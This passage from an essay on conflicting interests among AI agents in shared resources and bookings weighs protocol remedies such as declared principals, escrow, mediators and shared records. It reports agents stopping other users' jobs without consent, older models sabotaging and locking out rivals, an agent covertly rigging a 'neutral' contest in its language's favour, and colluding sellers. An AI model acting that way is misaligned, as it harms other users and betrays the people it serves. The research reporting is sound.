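The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a good total can hide a bad outcome for the user whose job was stopped.

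In the group bookings, agents often committed before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in context in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed episodes with a check in the MCP server that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these episodes, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. This is one of the few cases where a technical rule fixed much of the problem without anyone having to judge the users' aims.

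These results apply better to guests sharing a block of rooms than to Ana and Hotel Mirante. The users' requests left room for compromise, and the coordinator could see all of them. A buyer and a seller would have good reason not to reveal their limits to the same agent.

### Which remedies fit in a message?

Reid and colleagues separate controls that organisations have to agree on, such as standards of conduct and ways to settle disputes, from those that shared infrastructure can supply, such as message formats. Most remedies for conflicting interests need some of each:

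| Remedy | What a message format can carry | What needs an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Declared principals | Whom the agent acts for and who pays it | Penalties for false declarations |
| Commitments with penalties | Who promised what, to whom and by when | Someone to judge disputed facts and collect the penalty |
| Escrow | Notices that money is on hold, released or returned | A trusted holder of the money |
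| Neutral mediator | Offers, limits and the decision | The mediator, its rules and its funding |
| Shared records | Signed messages in a fixed order | Someone to keep them and decide who may read them |

**Declared principals** would be the easiest to add. A2A lets developers define extensions, and an agent can mark one as required in its card. The agent must then return an error to any client that doesn't declare support. A group of hotels or travel companies could write an extension for principals and commissions and require it among themselves, without waiting for A2A's maintainers. Ana's assistant, as a client, could avoid agents whose cards don't list the extension.

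But disclosure can backfire. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who disclosed this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Software might do better if it used a disclosed commission to decide when to get a second quote, but that would need testing.

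**Commitments with penalties** work if breaking a promise costs more than it earns. If the hotel gains g by breaking one, an arbitrator would establish the breach with probability q, and the penalty is F, the hotel has a financial reason to keep its word when

q × F > g

Suppose a festival comes to Lisbon and the hotel could resell Ana's room for €150 more. If there is a 75% chance of proving the breach, the penalty has to exceed €200 to deter the hotel. A message can state that figure, and Reid and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that pay out automatically. These work well for facts a computer can check, such as a missed payment, but a person has to judge whether the room was on the ground floor.

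**Escrow** protects against a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing. A third party would hold Ana's €540 until she checked in. Escrow wouldn't help with the travel company's commission, because Ana would get the room that was booked. It also creates a new risk for the hotel, since a guest could stay and then deny having arrived.

**Neutral mediators** could fill the role that the coordinator had in the shared-resource tests. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every group size. When told to rank jobs by value, the lead agent beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But someone had to choose that goal, and it puts users with low-value jobs at a disadvantage.

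Agents can try to set up a neutral procedure themselves. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Older models sabotaged each other and often ended the conflict by locking the others out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages. One agent, assigned Rust, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then gave up on what their users had asked for. The truce was better than sabotage, but two of the three users might reasonably object to it.

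Even a perfectly neutral mediator can't secure every worthwhile deal. Suppose Ana would pay up to €450 and the hotel would accept €400. Ana has a reason to understate her limit and the hotel has a reason to overstate its own, but if both do, they can miss a deal that would have suited them. In "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading" (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without money from outside. Their result applies when each side alone knows what the item is worth to it, and a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.

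**Shared records** help with disputes about who sent what, and message formats can supply most of what the records need. But a record doesn't settle what the words in it meant. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for 18 units of coffee with the delivery date 03-07-2026. Both agents would have signed the same record in good faith, though the buyer's agent meant 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent read 18 crates on 3 July.

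Records that everyone can see also change how agents behave. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, A and B, and a shared record showed that A had just completed a job. To complete eight jobs, some agents had to choose B. If each agent had known the capacities and chosen A with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. In runs where all nine chose A after seeing the record, they completed fewer and left B idle. A public list of room prices could likewise lead every assistant to choose the same hotel. The colluding sellers also used this kind of list.

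### Should a protocol take sides?

There is a good case for keeping all of this out of the core specifications. Trade depends on people wanting different things, and a truthfulness rule that stopped the hotel from lying about its cheapest room might also stop Ana's assistant from calling €400 its best offer when she would pay €450. Courts tend to treat the lie about the room as misrepresentation and the bluff about the price as ordinary bargaining, but the line varies between countries, so a committee of technology companies is poorly placed to draw it for everyone. A rule that agents must serve their users' interests would have the same flaw as FIPA's rule about beliefs, because nobody outside the agent could check whether it complied.

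David Clark and colleagues made a related argument about the internet in "Tussle in Cyberspace" (2002). They advised designers to expect lasting conflicts between users, companies and governments, and to allow different outcomes in different places instead of building one side's victory into the technology.

That is a strong argument for staying neutral about what agents' owners want, but it is only a weak reason not to give agents a standard way to state it. A2A could define fields for "acts for" and "paid by" without ruling on which commissions are acceptable, just as an Agent Card lists login methods without A2A choosing among them. At first, Ana's assistant could learn very little from an empty field, because most honest companies would leave it empty too. Travel companies that charge customers a fixed fee and take no commission would gain the most from filling it in. Once enough of them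 did, the assistant could ask the others why they hadn't.
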